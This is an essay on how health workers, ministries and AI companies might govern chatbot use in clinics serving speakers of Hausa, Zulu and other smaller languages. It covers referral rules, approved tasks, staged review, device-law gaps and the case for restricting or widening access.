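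Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 pregnant women visit a group of health posts and 20 of them need to go to hospital. The health workers alone would send 14 of the 20, plus 50 women who don't need to go. The chatbot would correctly flag 4 of the 6 they miss, but would wrongly reassure them about 3 of the 14. If the health workers always followed the chatbot, 15 of the 20 would go. Under the one-way rule, which lets the chatbot add referrals but not cancel them, 18 would go. However, if the chatbot raised a false alarm for 3% of the 930 women who don't need hospital care and whom the health workers would not send, 28 more women would travel unnecessarily, and some of them could not easily afford it. The trials in Lahore, Nairobi and Kano did not test such a rule.

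### Checking the drug and the patient's understanding

It is safer to look up the disease in a local guideline and compare both the drug and the dose with the chatbot's answer than to check only the dose. In the Georgian dental study, the main problem was the choice of antibiotic rather than the dose. A dentist who looked up co-amoxiclav could find that the chatbot's dose was normal for that drug and miss that the patient should have had plain amoxicillin.

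A clinician who is competent in English should usually ask in English, since the answers were better in English in most of the tests. But she should add the patient's most important words in the original language. In the invented case, the message could be in English but include the pregnant woman's Hausa sentence about the baby "sleeping" and a question about what it might mean. This approach has some indirect support from *Med-CoReasoner*, the system that reasons in two languages, which improved exam scores in Swahili. A health worker with weak English should use whichever language lets her describe the patient accurately. For the best models, the loss in accuracy from asking in Zulu is probably less serious than leaving out a danger sign.

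The last step is to check that the patient understood. The health worker can ask the woman to say in her own words what she will do when she leaves. If she mentions the tablets but not the hospital, the health worker knows what to explain again. This check is weaker if the chatbot is also the interpreter, because a phrase it mistranslated into Hausa may look correct when it translates her answer back into English. In that case, the woman could point to the hospital on a map, or a Hausa speaker could listen by phone.

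Making a plan before reading the chatbot's advice is a hard habit to keep up under pressure. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 6 of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first did not always do so, even with a researcher there to help. A clinic could make the habit easier by putting a box for the health worker's own plan above the box for the chatbot's advice in the patient record.

### What a clinic or ministry can arrange

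A ban on chatbots in clinical work would be hard to enforce because a ministry can't easily see what nurses type into their own phones. It would also give nurses a reason to hide any mistakes a chatbot led them to make. An approved tool would at least leave a record, but it would not end informal use, judging by Catalonia, where ChatGPT is more popular with family doctors than the official assistant. The approved tool therefore has to be as quick and useful as the chatbots it is meant to replace.

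Approval should cover particular tasks. The table shows what a ministry might allow for a chatbot that has done well in local tests in English but has not been tested in Hausa.

| Task | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Explaining a term or a passage of a guideline in English | Allow |
| Suggesting questions to ask and danger signs to look for | Allow |
| Suggesting a drug or dose | Allow if the health worker checks the local guideline |
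| Advising that a patient need not go to hospital | Forbid |
| Interpreting between Hausa and English | Allow only if no bilingual person is available, even by phone |

The rule on interpreting reflects the Seattle study, in which machine translations into Somali were far more dangerous than professional ones. Newer chatbots may be far better, but a ministry should test them in Hausa before relying on them. A telephone rota of bilingual nurses would help many posts that have no interpreter. In an emergency with nobody to call, an imperfect translation may be better than none, especially if the health worker refers the patient whenever there is any doubt.

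Reporting a bad answer must be easy. In Kano, where a report meant extra paperwork, health workers hardly ever filed one, even though many later agreed that the advice had contained errors. A short voice message to the district office, with a screenshot and the patient's original words, would take a minute. Someone in the ministry then has to compare reports from different districts to find faults that recur. Participants in a British workshop, which MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes, suggested that clinicians and the health system act as "smoke detectors" for medical software used outside its proper scope. (The MHRA is the UK's medicines and devices regulator.)

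Privacy rules should cover more than names. Penda's clinics in Nairobi removed the patient's name before sending the record to OpenAI. But in a village, a patient's age, pregnancy and husband's job may be enough to identify her, and a recording also contains her voice. Health workers should leave out any detail that isn't needed to answer the medical question. For an approved tool, the contract can specify who stores the messages and whether the company may train on them, but a ministry has no contract for the free accounts that its nurses open themselves. BJGP Life's *Who benefits from artificial intelligence in health care?* (2026), an opinion article, warns that people in poorer countries may supply clinical data for systems that others own and profit from. It also recommends contract clauses that let a health system suspend or withdraw an unsafe tool.

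### Review that loosens in stages

Two pilots in the US state of Utah offer a model for supervising an approved tool. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one that began in October 2026. In it, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions each day. After that, doctors review a weekly sample.

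The other pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately is a good idea because a system can be reliable with blood pressure tablets but not with insulin. A ministry should count each language separately for the same reason.

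The patient numbers used in Utah would be much too small for a health post. Nolla's system covers only creams and similar treatments, excludes severe acne, and can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance. A general chatbot at a health post would get questions about anything. If 2% of them concerned an emergency, the 600 patients in the first two stages would include about 12 emergencies. Even if the chatbot handled all 12 correctly, its true miss rate for emergencies could still be about one in five. The ministry should loosen the review of emergencies only after the chatbot has handled enough of them correctly, however many ordinary questions it has answered well.

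Reviewing advice afterwards also carries more risk at a health post. A doctor who reviews advice the next day can usually correct a poor choice of acne cream without lasting harm, but may be too late to help the woman whose baby has stopped moving. Until a chatbot has passed a separate test on emergencies, a senior clinician should approve any advice to keep a patient with a danger sign at home. A new version of the model should return to the first stage, as should any language in which reviewers find a critical failure.

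Even a carefully staged rollout can be controversial. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the renewal pilot in April 2026, three months after it began. In *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce defended the program as a way to test AI in a controlled environment, under a safety plan that officials had vetted. A ministry would be wise to involve its own medical and nursing councils before a pilot begins.

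### What only the company can do

A ministry can test the current version of a chatbot, but only the company knows when the underlying model will change and can put a warning on every user's screen. OpenAI's safety figure for its clinician product is not broken down by language. A useful safety report would include the number of medical questions tested in each language, the number of critical failures, the version tested, and whether local clinicians marked the answers. It should also include how often the answer changed when testers repeated a question, because Everett and colleagues found that identical cases could produce different diagnoses.

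Where no test results exist for a language, the chatbot could tell the user that. A general disclaimer that it is not intended for diagnosis is the same in English and Hausa, so it gives a health worker no reason to be more careful in Hausa. A better warning would be written in Hausa, appear only with medical questions, and state that nobody has tested the chatbot's medical advice in that language. It should also include advice not to delay sending a patient with danger signs to hospital. Otherwise, the warning may make the health worker distrust the chatbot when it correctly recommends hospital.

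Companies should also announce model changes in advance and keep the old version available for a few weeks. Even short notice would help, since ten clinicians could check 300 emergency questions in one working day. Companies that build medical tools on someone else's model need this notice too. According to the law firm Katten, a discussion paper from the US regulator, the FDA, raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the finished device.

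*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing American health-care providers want the law to put more of the responsibility for these tools on their makers, who they argue are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is even stronger for a health post in northern Nigeria, which can't evaluate a language model at all. But a company in California doesn't know which drugs the post has in stock, so the health ministry still has to check that the advice fits local care.

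### Why device law can miss a general chatbot

Medical device law usually starts from what the maker says a product is for. In the UK, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, and the regulator looks for that intention in the labelling, instructions and advertising. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also relies on the manufacturer's intended purpose.

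Suppose two companies use the same language model. One sells an app called Midwife Helper that recommends which pregnant women should go to hospital, and the other offers a chatbot for "everyday questions". A health worker asks both about a pregnant woman with a fever and gets the same answer. The first product is very probably a medical device, so its maker has to provide evidence of safety and monitor it after release. The second company may have none of these duties. The law thus puts the heavier burden on the company that was open about its product's medical purpose, even though far more health workers may use the other product.

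The Utah acne pilot shows the same imbalance. Nolla openly offers a medical service, so Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked whether its system is a device and whether the FDA had authorised it. She told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. A general chatbot can discuss acne and more dangerous conditions without raising these questions in the same way, because its developer makes fewer medical claims about it.

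Participants in the MHRA workshop thought that a product's regulatory status should depend on what it does and the risks it poses, not on a disclaimer. The workshop report is not MHRA policy. Participants also considered "You have this disease" to be medical advice, but not "You may have this disease". That distinction is easily lost in a smaller language. A chatbot could drop the "may" when translating its answer into Hausa, or a health worker could drop it when passing the answer on.

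The United States has a further exemption. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely mainly on them.

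In January 2026 the FDA widened its reading of this exemption to include software that gives a single recommendation. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency did so without asking for public comment, and that the new guidance doesn't specifically mention AI.

The fourth condition is hard to apply to a language model. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* warns makers that a professional may need information about the training data to review a recommendation independently. The condition also works only if the professional can judge the reasons given, and the results in Kano show that professionals cannot always do this.

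The FDA lists software whose advice needs a response within 24 hours among its examples of software that remains a device. Advice to send the pregnant woman to hospital today would fit that description, but only if the maker intended its product to give such advice. The study by Weissman and colleagues found that general models readily gave advice of the kind reserved for authorised devices. The rules therefore cover software intended to give urgent advice, but may not apply to general chatbots that also give it.

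### Rules still in the making

The FDA is now looking at generative AI, which produces text or images. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, no medical device on the US market used it in a regulated way as of September 2026. In August the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that explicitly does not propose any change in policy. According to Katten's summary of its main ideas, regulators would set stricter requirements for devices that act more independently and whose mistakes have more serious consequences. Makers would first test a device on benchmarks and then confirm its competence in clinical use, much as doctors train. DHInsights adds that a device could have a defined scope of practice and be re-evaluated periodically.

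A scope of practice would suit smaller languages because it could specify languages as well as tasks. A chatbot might be competent to advise on childhood fevers in Swahili but not in Wolof. However, the paper concerns medical devices, so such a system might not cover general chatbots unless the law also changed what counts as a device.

Governments can adopt or ignore advice from the World Health Organization (WHO). BJGP Life lists safeguards from WHO guidance on large AI models, including evidence of safety, language access, audits after release and ways for patients to seek redress. *WHO warns Europe’s AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of countries in the WHO's European region use AI in diagnosis, but only one in 12 has a strategy for governing it.

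A country can have a national AI policy but no rules for clinics. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* treats a national policy as one sign that a language is ready for safety work, and counts a language if at least one country where people speak it has a policy. Hausa could therefore qualify because of one country's policy, even though that policy may not mention chatbots in consultations and health workers across the border may have no guidance.

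Health ministries in countries such as Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, India and Pakistan can act before medical device law is updated. As employers, they can tell staff which tasks are allowed, and as buyers, they can demand safety results for the languages their patients speak. They have less influence over free chatbots that they neither buy nor approve. One solution would be to base a company's duties on how its chatbot is actually used as well as on its stated purpose. A company whose records show many clinical questions in Hausa would have to publish safety results for Hausa, warn users if there are none, and announce model changes.

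OpenAI has reported how fast clinical use is growing, so it could hardly object that such use is unforeseeable. A harder objection to answer is that companies might respond to regulation by blocking medical questions in languages that earn them little. For that reason, starting with these limited duties seems better than requiring full approval of a general chatbot as a medical device.

### Restriction or wider access

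Chatbots and clinicians both make mistakes, so a better argument for keeping untested chatbots out of clinical work is that the patient at the health post did not choose the chatbot, may not know that the health worker used it, and can't read its English answer. If she comes to harm, the chatbot's role may go unnoticed, so the same fault can harm other patients for years. Tolerating such use also makes it harder for tested tools to succeed. Participants in the MHRA workshop feared that strict limits on regulated products would drive users to general chatbots without those limits, so they recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice.

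This argument makes a persuasive case for records and limits, but a complete stop could backfire. If the main companies blocked medical questions in Zulu, some health workers would ask in English and leave out what the patient said. Others might turn to open-weight models, which no company can switch off once downloaded. In *HealMed*, those models lost far more accuracy in Zulu than the proprietary ones did, so the block could move users from a fairly good chatbot to a much worse one. The block would also deny Zulu speakers a service that English speakers keep.

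Supporters of wider access base their case on the care patients get now. Penda's reviewers found serious risks in some of the clinicians' own notes, and many health posts have less support than a Nairobi clinic. Where a health worker has nobody to call, even an imperfect chatbot can save lives, and each month of delay does harm that incident reports don't record. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) similarly warns that badly designed rules can delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents companies that would profit from lighter rules, but its warning about delay still holds.

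Poor care leaves room for improvement, but it is not evidence that a chatbot would provide it. This argument applies to health workers like those in Kano, yet the model's advice did not clearly improve their plans. The more promising results from Nairobi came from a tool built into the clinics' records, after months of coaching. Neither study tested advice in Hausa or Swahili. Newer models should do better, but the case for access depends on evidence that they do so for these patients.

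Neither the case for access nor the case for restriction supports one rule for all uses. The case for access is strongest where a mistake is easy to correct or the chatbot only prompts the health worker to ask another question, while restriction makes most sense where the chatbot's answer could keep a sick patient at home or nobody in the room can check its translation. A ministry could therefore allow the safer tasks immediately and add others in each language as test results come in.
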